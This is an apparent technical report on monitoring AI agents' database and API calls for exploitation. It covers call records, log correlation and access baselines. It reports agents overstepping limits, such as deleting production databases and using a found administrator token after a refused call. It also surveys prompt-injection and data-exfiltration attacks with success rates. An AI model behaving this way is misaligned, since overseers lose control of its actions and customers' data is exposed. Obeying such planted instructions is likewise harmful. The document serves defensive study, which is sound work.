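# Monitoring AI agents' calls to internal APIs and databases for signs of exploitation

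## How AI agents reach internal data, and what counts as an exploit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call, and with what arguments, to carry out a request. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as one that runs a database query or one that sends a command to an internal API, the interface through which a company's own programs exchange data. Companies use agents to analyse sales figures, answer customers and handle tickets, and the agents hold working credentials for systems that outsiders cannot reach. Anyone who gains influence over an agent can use those credentials. Security teams monitor for this by recording the agent's calls, working out what normal use looks like and investigating calls that differ from it.

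A hypothetical retailer has a customer-support agent that handles 2,000 sessions a day. A session is everything the agent does in response to one request or conversation, from the first input to the final reply. The agent can read two tables, customers and orders, and write replies to tickets.

### From a question to a database query

For example, a customer might tell a retailer's AI agent that her parcel has not arrived. The program that hosts the agent combines her message with the retailer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model as a single text, called the prompt. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, such as an order lookup with her order number. A tool call is one request from the agent to an API, database or other function, together with its arguments and result. Ordinary code, rather than the model,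 executes the call, either directly or through a gateway, which is a server between agents and internal systems where a company can check and log the traffic.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to tools. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how a host application connects the model to MCP servers through MCP clients. Each server exposes tools that may work on files, APIs, command-line programs or cloud services. MCP servers don't always check who is calling. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, over 40% of which exposed their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard for delegated access, and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The survey covered remote servers,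 so a company's internal gateway may be more or less secure.

The database or API then checks any credentials on the call, executes the query and returns rows. The host program adds the rows to the prompt and runs the model again, which may produce another call or the reply to the customer. Text that strangers have typed into the order table, such as a delivery note, can therefore end up in the same prompt as the retailer's instructions.

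### Whose permissions a call uses

The account under which a call runs is its acting identity, and it may not belong to the person who made the request. Often it is a shared service account. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among eight vulnerabilities of data agents, which answer analytical questions by querying databases. The shared account can read far more than most users are allowed to, and because every request goes through it, the database cannot apply rules for individual users. In the paper's example, a user asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table, and the agent opens a table of taxpayers' personal records that the user's own account could not have opened.

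The alternative is delegation, in which the call carries the requesting user's permissions and a query fails if that user could not have run it. The retailer's customers have no database accounts, so delegation would require an order API that returns only the logged-in customer's rows. The retailer has not built one, and its agent uses a service account that can read every row of both tables.

### The confused deputy

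Security researchers have known about this kind of gap since at least 1988, when Hardy published *The confused deputy*. The deputy is a privileged program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy failure as an action on a resource that the access rules allow the agent, but not the user, to access. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the figures with its administrative rights. Delegation closes this particular gap because the call no longer uses the agent's wider rights.

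An agent's request need not come from the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent given the harmless task of summarising the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the task's read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and executes. The payment service has authenticated its caller correctly, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

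A prompt injection is untrusted content that the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the attacker plants it in something the agent reads, such as a ticket or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that defenders misjudge the problem by treating it like SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data and commands separate whatever the input, but a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks that training models to favour instructions over data, or marking which passages are data, reduces the risk but doesn't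 remove it, so he emphasises limiting what a confused agent can do and logging its calls.

### Four causes of a harmful call

The most direct cause is a malicious user. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public case in which a chatbot took an order number from the customer's message and looked it up without checking who owned the order. The numbers followed a fixed pattern with six digits, so an outsider could try them one after another, and the chatbot disclosed other customers' email addresses and shipping details. A malicious user may also use a pretext. In one task from *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark, a support agent has case files containing both shareable and restricted records, and a requester demands all of them on a regulatory pretext.

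Indirect prompt injection is a separate cause, but in support work it overlaps with the first, because a customer's message is both a request and untrusted content. *MATRA* (2026) models a customer who emails a support agent an attachment with hidden instructions. The agent then queries other customers' records and sends them out, all within a single turn. The rated likelihood of a successful injection stayed high even when the agent's sandbox was cut off from the network, because the agent's job is to read customer emails. The distinction still matters to an investigator, because planted text can take effect in someone else's session, and that person may have done nothing wrong.

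An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials, such as an access token or a database password, and call the API without the agent, so there is no model to refuse the request. A sound access policy does not prevent this by itself because, as *Delegation Without Trust* points out, a policy engine that decides correctly on a forged or replayed credential still authorises the wrong party.

Sometimes an agent causes damage without an attacker. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three incidents in which an agent deleted a production database. In July 2025, an agent on the Replit platform deleted one during a declared code freeze. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club ran a teardown command using an outdated description of the infrastructure. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS hit a credential mismatch, found a token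 with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume that held the database and its backups.

Kaya and colleagues, who also make a database tool, tested small open-weight models on nine database engines. They restricted the agents' permissions and left an administrator's credential in an application table. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw the credential in 70 trials and used it in 20, accounting for most of the cases. The researchers added this analysis after the fact, and larger models may behave differently. In most of these cases, the agent had a call refused, then read a secret, then made a call under an administrator's name. An intruder might follow the same sequence, which makes it hard for a monitor to tell the two apart.

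Someone exploits an agent when they use it to obtain data or cause effects they are not entitled to. They may do this by giving the agent malicious requests or by planting instructions in content it reads. Using the agent's stolen credentials also counts, even though the attacker then uses the agent's access without involving its model. Errors or overreach by the agent itself do not count as exploits, however much damage they cause.

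### Permitted, requested, and serving the task

*DelegateGuard* (2026) describes how an agent that gets its authority from its user can end up using it for another party or purpose. To catch this, an investigator has to ask whether the acting identity's permissions allow the call, whether the user asked for it, and whether it helps with work that the company deployed the agent to do for this user. For the support agent, the answers to these three questions soon differ.

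| Call by the support agent | Permitted | Requested by the user | Serves the task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an order because its owner asks about it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads the owner's address to check a delivery complaint | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reads a neighbour's address because a customer asks for it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads 300 customers' records because of text planted in an order note | Yes | No | No | Yes |
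| Reads the same 300 records through a badly written query | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tries to read a payroll table because a customer asks for it | No | Yes | No | Attempt only |

Checking whether a call is permitted rarely distinguishes exploits from legitimate calls here, because the service account may read every row. An order API limited to the logged-in customer's data would refuse the request for the neighbour's address and both bulk reads. Checking whether the user asked for the data is also unreliable, because a good agent looks up things the user never mentioned, and a malicious customer asks for data he should not have. Of the three questions, the best is whether the call serves the task, because the answer is no for every exploit in the table.

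Even a monitor that answered all three questions correctly could not tell from the answers alone whether a call was an exploit. The planted order note and the badly written query produce the same reads and the same three answers, so the monitor would also have to find out what prompted the call.

### Attacks on data agents in 2026

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of data agents among the 2026 studies. They turned the eight vulnerabilities into 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 attacks for each, using the real table and column names of the target databases. They ran the attacks against four open-source agents and two commercial services, then repeated them on one agent with three other models, for a total of 3,075 tests. The attacker was either an outsider who contributes data or an insider who types prompts, and could not change the model or the database software. The table gives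 success rates for the techniques closest to data theft, plus one that only corrupts the answer. For the theft techniques, any unauthorised effect counted as a success.

| Technique | Four open-source agents | Databricks Genie Code | BigQuery agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands planted in table fields | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| Long session that crowds out the security policy | 0–64% | 0% | 24% |
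| False claims of access rights planted in data | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Protected value rebuilt from allowed queries, planned by the attacker | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Protected value rebuilt from allowed queries, planned by the agent | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |
| False rule planted in a document, to distort a figure | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |

With 25 attacks per technique, one success changes a rate by four percentage points, so small gaps mean little. Some of the low open-source scores also reflect incompetence, since one agent, DataInterpreter, often failed to connect to the database. Checking calls one at a time can miss the rebuilding attacks, because each query can be within policy. For example, an attacker can ask for the total tax of all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives, and subtract to find that person's tax.

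Delegation, the obvious remedy for an over-powerful account, limits an agent to the rights of the user it is serving. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can still exploit such an agent. In the system it tested, the database agent could reach a private table of social security numbers only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker planted instructions in a public table and waited for such a user to ask a harmless question that touched the planted row. The hijacked agent then fetched the numbers with the user's legitimate rights, and another agent emailed them out. One attack succeeded per 4 to 9 such questions with GPT-4.1 mini, per 9 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and per 17 to 56 with GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 never sent the email, but when the instructions asked it to copy the numbers into the public table instead, it sometimes complied, at worst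 about once in 78 questions. All of these models date from 2025.

Newer models resist simple attacks better, but unevenly. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant whose only tool could fetch any web address, including an administrative interface closed to outsiders. In April 2026 they tried each attack ten times on each of seven models. When asked directly for the user records, three models leaked them all ten times and Gemini 3 Pro Preview leaked them seven times, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the study. A stricter system prompt with a list of allowed addresses stopped all the direct attacks. But it made Llama 3.3 more vulnerable to instructions planted in a concert review, which succeeded ten times out of ten, up from six. The ten attempts shared one conversation, so they are not independent trials.

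GPT-5.2's clean record did not carry over to the data agents. When Wang and colleagues ran one of their open-source agents on it, database commands planted in table fields worked 48% of the time, compared with 24% on the older DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 did better against most other techniques. These results fit David C's argument that better models reduce the risk without removing the vulnerability.

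Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in 14 fields of work beyond databases, using an automated attacker that refined each attack. The attacks succeeded in about a quarter of cases even against Claude Code, the most robust agent framework they tested. Agents built on two of the frameworks, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out the harmful action and then refused afterwards, so a refusal in the final reply is not evidence that the agent's earlier calls were harmless.

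All these rates assume that the attack reaches the agent. None of the four studies measured how often attackers try, and little of the wider literature covers tool misuse. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 4.7% dealt with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes. Even an attack that rarely works can succeed regularly if the agent encounters it often enough. Suppose the support agent reads a poisoned order note in one of every fifty sessions, or 40 sessions a day. An attack that works once in 500 readings would then succeed about every twelve days. At one in nine, one of the average rates that Naik and colleagues measured with GPT-4.1 mini, it would succeed about four times a day.

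## What to record about each call

A call record stores who caused one tool call, what the agent asked for and what came back. It needs enough detail for an investigator to tell the planted order note from the badly written query. David C advises companies to work out how an attacker might corrupt their system and what normal use looks like, then log enough to identify suspicious activity. He thinks the logs could include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls.

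### One record, field by field

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent about a gift that someone else ordered for her. The agent reads the order, whose delivery note contains planted instructions to copy 300 customers' details into a different ticket. The table shows the record of the database call the agent then makes and, for each field, the question an investigator could not answer without it.

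| Field | Value in this record | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1174 | Which other calls belong to the same piece of work? |
| Trace identifier | `7c1e40b2` | Which entries in other logs describe this call? |
| Requesting user | Customer 20881 | Whose request was the agent handling? |
| Acting identity | `support_svc`, a shared service account | Whose permissions allowed the call? |
| Agent and model version | Support agent 3.2, model build 0914 | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? |
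| Tool | `run_query` | Which function did the agent use? |
| Query text | `SELECT name, email, address FROM customers LIMIT 300` | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Tables and columns | customers: name, email, address | Did the call touch sensitive data? |
| Rows and bytes returned | 300 rows, 27,000 bytes | How much data came out? |
| Rows changed | 0 | Did the call alter or delete anything? |
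| Error status | None | Did the call succeed? |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:02:31 UTC | What happened before and after it? |
| Destination of output | The prompt, then a reply on ticket 5519, opened by customer 31407 | Who received the data? |
| Content read beforehand | The customer's message, then order 77120 with a delivery note typed by customer 31407 | What could have prompted the call? |

The destination and the earlier content show that this was an exploit, because the person who typed the delivery note also opened the ticket that received the data. If a badly written query had caused the read, there would be no planted note and probably no reply to a stranger's ticket.

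The host can add the destination only after the query finishes, when another call sends the data out. The link between the query and that call may be uncertain because a model can summarise or encode what it has read.

The record needs a separate field for columns because a query that begins `SELECT *` returns every column without naming any. It also needs a row count because you can't tell from the query text how many rows matched. Row counts can mislead, though, because a query for the total tax of a region returns one row however many it reads. An attacker who rebuilds a protected value from several such totals would leave very small row counts. Error status matters even when a call returns no data, since David C expects attackers to need several attempts and thinks failed calls could expose them early.

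The content the agent read before the call is the hardest field to record well. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each retrieved document's identifier, source, author and age, together with a hash of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, so an investigator could check whether the delivery note in the database today is the one the agent read. The paper also proposes logging where a tool's output sits in the final prompt, because models tend to follow instructions near the end. It is a position paper and does not test these recommendations.

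### Four places to collect the data

A call passes through the agent's host, perhaps a gateway, and then an API, a database, or both. A company can log different fields at each place, so no single log contains them all.

| Information | Agent's host | Gateway | API | Database audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message and content read beforehand | Yes | Only if the host forwards it | No | No |
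| Requesting user | Yes | Only if the host forwards it | With delegation | With delegation |
| Tool and arguments | Yes | Yes, for calls routed through it | Only the resulting request | Only the resulting query |
| Tables and columns touched | Only what the query text names | Only what the query text names | If the API logs its own queries | Yes |
| Rows returned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the settings |
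| Where the data went next | Yes, if an agent tool sent it | Only for tools routed through it | No | No |
| Stolen credentials used without the agent | No | Only for calls routed through it | Yes, for API tokens | Yes, for database passwords |

The host has the most context, but its log records what the agent requested rather than what the database did. A tool called `get_order` might run three queries, and a stored procedure can read tables that its caller never names. An audit log at the database records these operations.

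Companies monitored databases this way long before they had AI agents, using database activity monitoring products. These products read the audit log, copy the database's network traffic or run a sensor on its server. They store each SQL statement, with the account and time, outside the database, where its administrators can't easily alter the record. Most can also raise an alert when a statement breaks a rule, for example when an unfamiliar account reads the payroll table. Such a product could catch a thief who uses the agent's password to connect from an unknown machine, a connection the host's log would not record. But it has no access to the conversation, so the support agent's 300-row read would look like a valid query from a known account.

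### Joining the logs

Each log entry needs a shared identifier so that investigators can follow a call from one log to the next. Web developers use a standard for this called W3C Trace Context. The program that starts a piece of work generates a random identifier, and every later program passes it on and writes it in its log.

For agents, the host would generate the identifier and attach it to each tool call. The Model Context Protocol project has documented that the identifier can go in a metadata field called `_meta`, and some software already puts it there. For example, the tracing code in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds it to outgoing tool calls. An API can receive the identifier in an ordinary web header.

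The identifier is harder to attach to a database query, which has no header. The usual solution is to append it to the query as a comment, which doesn't change the result but appears in any log that keeps the full text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for database client spans* describes this method, which is still in development and off by default. Adding the comment can slow some databases down, including MySQL when a program prepares a query once and reuses it.

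The retailer needs the identifier because every query runs under `support_svc`. If its 2,000 daily sessions last three minutes each and are spread evenly through the day, about four are running at any moment. The database log would show when the 300-row read happened, but without an identifier, any of the sessions running then could have caused it. The identifier lets an investigator trace the query to session 1174, and from there to the customer and the delivery note.

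A shared account also hides password theft, since an attacker using the stolen password appears under the same name as the agent. To look for this, the retailer can compare the logs in the other direction, checking that every query by `support_svc` matches a call at the host. An unmatched query needs an explanation but doesn't prove theft, because a lost log entry or an engineer borrowing the account would leave the same gap. An attacker who has seen earlier queries could also fake a match by copying an identifier, but it would point to a session that had already ended.

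### Host or gateway

Researchers disagree about where to collect the main record. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue for collecting it on the host. They built a monitoring system for Uber that ran for more than ten months and reached over 7,200 machines. Its sensor reads the files that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on employees' laptops. Once an hour, it uses these files to reconstruct each session, including the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. It also lists installed software packages and MCP server settings.

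In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to summarize a ticket, but it reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and then contacts a website. A log of the calls alone would show the file read and the web request but not that the user had only wanted a summary. They also object that a gateway requires changes to the host software and doesn't work with streamed responses. They think detection could start from a gateway if hosts sent the original prompt and reasoning with each call, perhaps in a new MCP field.

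TraceAegis, a detector of abnormal sequences of calls, relies on gateway traces because prompts are often unavailable. A company that buys its agent from a vendor, for instance, may have no access to the prompts. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), written by staff at Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, favours a gateway because it gives a company one place to authenticate users, enforce rules and keep an audit trail for many agents.

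A gateway can only log traffic that passes through it. Errico and colleagues explain that MCP has two standard ways of connecting a client to a server. One uses HTTP, which a gateway can relay. In the other, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and communicates with it directly, so their messages don't cross the network. They add that users can install MCP servers themselves, often from community registries, without an engineer checking how data moves between them.

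Much of this disagreement stems from differences in who controls the host. Uber was monitoring other companies' software on thousands of laptops, so its engineers had to read whatever files that software left behind. The retailer runs its own host and can log prompts there. A gateway would still give it a second record that doesn't depend on the host's code being correct. A company that rents its agent may be able to record calls only at the gateway, the API and the database.

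The results from Uber don't show how much the extra context helps, because Li and colleagues never tested their detector without the prompts or the reasoning. They collected data from files hourly, so leaked credentials had often already left the company by the time the team detected them. They responded by adding hooks, small programs that run inside the agent's loop and can block a prompt before the tool sends it.

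### Adding a lower layer

Even the host's log can miss what happens inside a tool. A tool with tampered code can return the right answer while copying a password elsewhere, and the agent's transcript will look normal. But every file access and network connection requires a request to the operating system's kernel. A sensor that records these requests, known as system calls, can pick up actions that never appear in the transcript.

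*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests how much kernel evidence adds to application evidence. The study, carried out mainly at Amazon Web Services, covers 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For each session, the researchers saved the application evidence (the prompt, the transcript and the list of tools) and the kernel evidence (a trace of about 3,500 system events). They then trained or prompted ten detectors on one kind of evidence or both.

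Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average score over the ten detectors for four of the twelve kinds of attack.

| Attack | Application only | Kernel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
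| Planting references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The transcript contains almost no sign of the secret copying, because neither the read nor the write passes through the model. Planted references only change text, so they leave little for a kernel sensor to record. Combining transcript and kernel evidence gave all ten detectors their best scores when the training data included similar attacks. When King and colleagues left a whole family of attacks out of the training data, seven detectors still did best with both, and three did best with kernel evidence alone. Ready-made rules were much weaker, with the default rules of Falco, an open-source monitoring tool, scoring about 0.57.

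These results apply most directly to agents that run shell commands or third-party tools. The support agent only queries a database and writes ticket replies. A kernel trace of its host would show data arriving over the database connection, but usually not whose records the data contained. King and colleagues did not test database audit logs.

The method also depends on running each session in its own container, an isolated environment, so that each system event belongs to one session. A support agent that serves several customers from a single long-running program would mix their events. The retailer would probably gain more from the database's audit log, unless it adds tools whose code it doesn't trust.

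### What standard telemetry leaves out

Many companies will use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for monitoring data, instead of designing their own call record. Its conventions cover both database queries and AI agents, but the defaults leave out much of the record described above.

The database conventions are the more mature of the two, with most classed as stable by OpenTelemetry. By default, its software should remove sensitive values from the query text it collects. If the program sends the values separately as parameters, the log keeps the query text and omits the values. Otherwise, the software should replace each value with a question mark. Companies have to turn on recording of parameter values and the number of rows returned, and OpenTelemetry still marks the row count as in development. The general database conventions have no fields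 for the columns touched, the bytes returned or the rows changed.

OpenTelemetry's database conventions no longer have a field for the database account. The *Database semantic convention stability migration guide* lists `db.user` among the fields removed before the conventions became stable. A company that relies on these conventions therefore has to add its own field for the acting identity or get the identity from the database's audit log.

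The conventions for generative AI are less settled. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's site, OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in June 2026. They were still in development and had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, published before the move, includes fields for the conversation, the model, the tool's name and an identifier for each tool call. It makes the tool's arguments and results optional and recommends against capturing prompts and replies by default.

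Another gap is attribution. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the fields for an agent's name and version identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits. Those fields are enough for a developer looking for a bug, but an investigator also needs to know which user made the request.

These defaults make sense for engineers who want to know why a request was slow. With the defaults on, the retailer's record of the 300-row read would include the tool's name, the time and a query with no values, but not the row count, the delivery note or the reply that sent the data out.

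### Protecting the log

An attacker who can change the log can hide the exploit. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry among the attacks companies should monitor for, and King and colleagues' collection of attacks includes one that poisons an audit log. King and colleagues assume that their sensor works correctly, although it runs in the same container as the agent and a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it.

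The main protection is to send each record quickly to a separate system where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. The host should write one entry before it executes a call and another when the call finishes, so that a call that crashes the host still leaves a trace.

A company can also chain the entries by including in each one a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Someone who could rewrite the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one somewhere the log's administrators can't change it. An attacker who takes control of the host can still add false entries from then on. Comparing the host's log with the database's is a better check against this, because the attacker would have to falsify both.

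Stored prompts may contain instructions planted by an attacker, and a language model that analyses the logs could follow those instructions. The program that reads the logs should therefore treat them as untrusted content, and a model that summarises them shouldn't have tools that can change anything.

### The privacy cost of a full record

If the retailer stores the full result of every call, its log becomes a second copy of its customer database. The 300-row read would put 300 names, email addresses and home addresses in the log. Storage would be cheap, since at five calls per session and 20 kilobytes per call, the agent would produce about 200 megabytes a day. The bigger problem is that an attacker who breaks into the log gets customer data and conversations in one place, and that security staff can read what customers wrote.

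Uber accepted this drawback but added restrictions. Li and colleagues report that its system removes the passwords and similar secrets that automated scanning can find. It keeps the rest for 13 months, and only security staff have access. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before it went live. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a link to it in the ordinary monitoring data, so that a company can control access to each.

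Removing values altogether can destroy the evidence. If a question mark replaces the customer number, the query for a customer's own address is identical to the query for her neighbour's. The retailer can avoid this by replacing each customer number with a keyed hash, a code that it computes with a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so an investigator can check whether the requesting user owns the record without seeing either customer number. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because anyone could hash every possible customer number and look for a match.

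Hashing works less well for planted text, because a hash lets an investigator confirm that a suspected note is the one the agent read but can't recover a note that the attacker has since deleted. The retailer could keep the full prompts and results for 30 days in a restricted store, and keep the remaining fields, with keyed hashes, for a year. If it discovered an exploit after two months, it would still have a list of calls, row counts and destinations, but possibly no copy of the text that caused the exploit.

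## What a baseline of normal access contains

A baseline describes how an agent normally uses data, based on past sessions. The retailer's baseline might show that its support agent typically reads two customers' records per session, nearly always replies to the customer who asked, and has never read a date of birth. An anomaly is a departure from the baseline and may or may not result from an exploit.

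A permission list describes what an account may do, so it would not have flagged the 300-row read in session 1174, which was permitted. A signature describes a known attack, such as a fragment of SQL that attackers often type into web forms. The agent's query was ordinary SQL, so a signature for SQL injection would not have matched it. A baseline would have flagged the read because 300 customers is far more than the agent usually reads. But a baseline also flags harmless but unusual work, and it misses exploits that look like normal work, such as a customer asking for one neighbour's address.

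### From user profiles to learned SQL

Dorothy Denning set out the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that someone who breaks into a computer will use it abnormally. Her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal use of programs, files and other resources, with measures such as the number of events, the time between them and the resources they consume. It compares new audit records with this profile, so a defender can detect an intruder without knowing which weakness the intruder used.

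Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases*, applied this to SQL. They argue that detectors built for networks or operating systems can't protect a database from insiders, who are legitimate users and may have every right to the data. Their system summarises each query in the audit log at one of three levels of detail. For the query in session 1174, the summaries would be:

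| Level | Summary of `SELECT name, email, address FROM customers LIMIT 300` |
|---|---|
| Coarse | Reads three columns from one table |
| Medium | Reads three columns from customers and none from orders |
| Fine | Reads name, email and address from customers |

Each summary also covers the columns a query uses to choose its rows, but this query uses none. The limit of 300 does not appear at any level.

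If the database assigns users to roles, such as clerk or accountant, the system estimates which role most probably issued each query. For each role, it multiplies how common the role is by how often the role uses that command and those tables and columns. It raises an alarm if the most probable role isn't the user's. One column that a role had never used would make the product zero, so Kamra and colleagues blend each role's frequencies with the frequencies across all roles.

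They tested the system on 8,368 real queries from eight applications, treating each application as a role. To create anomalies, they relabelled normal queries as coming from a different application. The system missed few of these anomalies but raised many false alarms, perhaps because the database had 1,201 columns. Relabelling reasonably imitates an employee who strays into another department's data. It is a weaker test for a hijacked support agent, since the attacker can use queries that the agent runs every day.

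Profiles of tables and columns also omit quantity. *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a Purdue University thesis, points out that they can't detect a user who starts retrieving more data per query or querying more often.

Database vendors now sell a stricter version of the same idea. Oracle (2024) describes SQL Firewall, a feature of its database that learns which SQL an account normally runs. It strips comments and extra spaces from each statement and replaces the literal values, so queries that differ only in those values have the same query shape. Stripping comments helps the retailer, because the trace identifiers in its query comments would otherwise make every query look new. SQL Firewall also learns the network addresses, operating-system users and programs from which the account connects.

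An administrator reviews the statement shapes the software has learned and then turns on enforcement, which makes the baseline a list of permitted shapes. From then on, the database logs any statement whose shape isn't on the list and can also block it.

Under this approach, a violation may be an attack or simply a statement that the user has not run before, according to Oracle's current documentation. Oracle's claim that the approach produces no false positives is true only in the sense that a statement is either on the list or it isn't. In the document where it makes that claim, Oracle also warns that violations may surge after an application update.

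### Whose behaviour to describe

A baseline can describe an agent, a type of task, a requesting user or a tool. The choice matters because a value that is normal for one may be extreme for another.

Suppose that in 60 of its 2,000 daily sessions, the support agent checks for duplicate accounts by comparing the records of about ten customers. The rest are order questions, and 99% of those involve at most four customers. Across all sessions, the 99th percentile is 12 customers. An attacker who uses an order question to read ten customers' records would stay below that overall figure but far exceed the four customers that are normal for order questions.

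The retailer would therefore do better with a baseline for each type of task, as long as an attacker can't choose the type. If the model classifies the task, planted text could cause it to label an order question as a duplicate-account check. If customers pick a category when they open a ticket, a malicious customer can pick the one with the loosest limit. The host could instead allow the looser limit only when an employee has started the check.

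Baselines for individual users are harder to build. Kamra and colleagues found that a very active user's profile fits that person's past too closely and causes false alarms, while an inactive user's profile is too general and misses anomalies. They grouped users with similar queries and gave each group a profile. Most of the retailer's customers write once or twice a year, so the retailer would also need group profiles, such as one for private customers and one for business customers. An internal agent that the same 50 analysts use every day could have a baseline for each analyst. The retailer can still track individual customers by counting the sessions each one opens in a day. This could reveal someone who reads one stranger's record in each of 100 sessions, since each session would look normal by itself.

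A separate baseline for each tool helps when the tools differ in scope. A function that fetches one order should return only one, so it can safely have a limit of one, but `run_query` can return anything. SQL Firewall keeps one list per database account. If the retailer's returns agent also used `support_svc`, the two agents would share a list, and each could run the other's queries without causing a violation.

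### What to measure

The table gives a possible baseline for the support agent. The values are invented, and the last column gives an innocent reason why a session might exceed them.

| Measure | Typical session | Unusual session | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | More than 15 | A complicated complaint |
| Distinct customers read | 2 | More than 12 | A duplicate-account check |
| Rows returned | 8 | More than 90 | A customer with a long order history |
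| Tables and columns | Names, addresses, order details | Dates of birth | A new product with an age limit |
| Query shapes | Order lookups | A shape not seen before | The model has reworded a query |
| Share of calls that write | 20% | More than 50% | A customer with several open tickets |
| Failed calls | 0 | More than 2 | A renamed column |
| Hour | 08:00 to 22:00 | 03:00 | A customer abroad |
| Destination of output | The requesting customer's ticket | Another person's ticket | Two people asking about one parcel |

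Row counts and customer counts measure different things. A read of 300 rows could be one business customer's order history or the details of 300 customers, and only the second resembles theft. Some database products already record how many rows a query returns. Oracle's *Audit Vault and Database Firewall FAQ* describes policies that do this and raise an alert if the number suggests that someone is taking data out. Counting customers is more work. The query in session 1174 returned no customer numbers, so the host would have to count distinct email addresses instead.

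Measures are more useful in a baseline when they rarely change during normal access. Every ticket has a new number, so a baseline of ticket numbers would flag every reply. It is more useful to check whether the ticket belongs to the requesting customer, because it almost always does. Similarly, activity at 03:00 is a more meaningful anomaly for an internal agent whose users work in one office than for an agent that answers customers worldwide.

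According to Oracle's setup guide, SQL Firewall captures only statements that succeed, so its list can't show how often an agent's calls normally fail. The retailer would have to get that rate from the host's log or the database's audit log.

A baseline can also include the order of calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes how TraceAegis checks new call sequences against learned templates.

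### Setting thresholds

The simplest threshold is a quantile. The support agent's 99th percentile is 12 customers, meaning that it read the records of 12 or fewer customers in 99% of past sessions. If the retailer flags every session above 12, it should expect about 20 flagged sessions a day even when nobody attacks. With ten measures and a 99th-percentile threshold on each, up to 10% of harmless sessions could exceed at least one threshold, so the retailer has to consider how many flagged sessions its staff can review when it sets the thresholds.

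To measure how extreme a session is, the retailer needs a score that compares the session's distance from the middle with the usual spread. A quantile doesn't distinguish a session with 13 customers from one with 300 if both exceed it. A single extreme value can distort the mean and the standard deviation, which many people would use for this score.

For example, suppose ten past sessions read the records of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 12 and 300 customers, and the last was an exploit that nobody noticed. The mean is 32.8 and the standard deviation is about 94. The exploit inflates the standard deviation so much that it is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and a common rule that flags anything beyond three would miss it.

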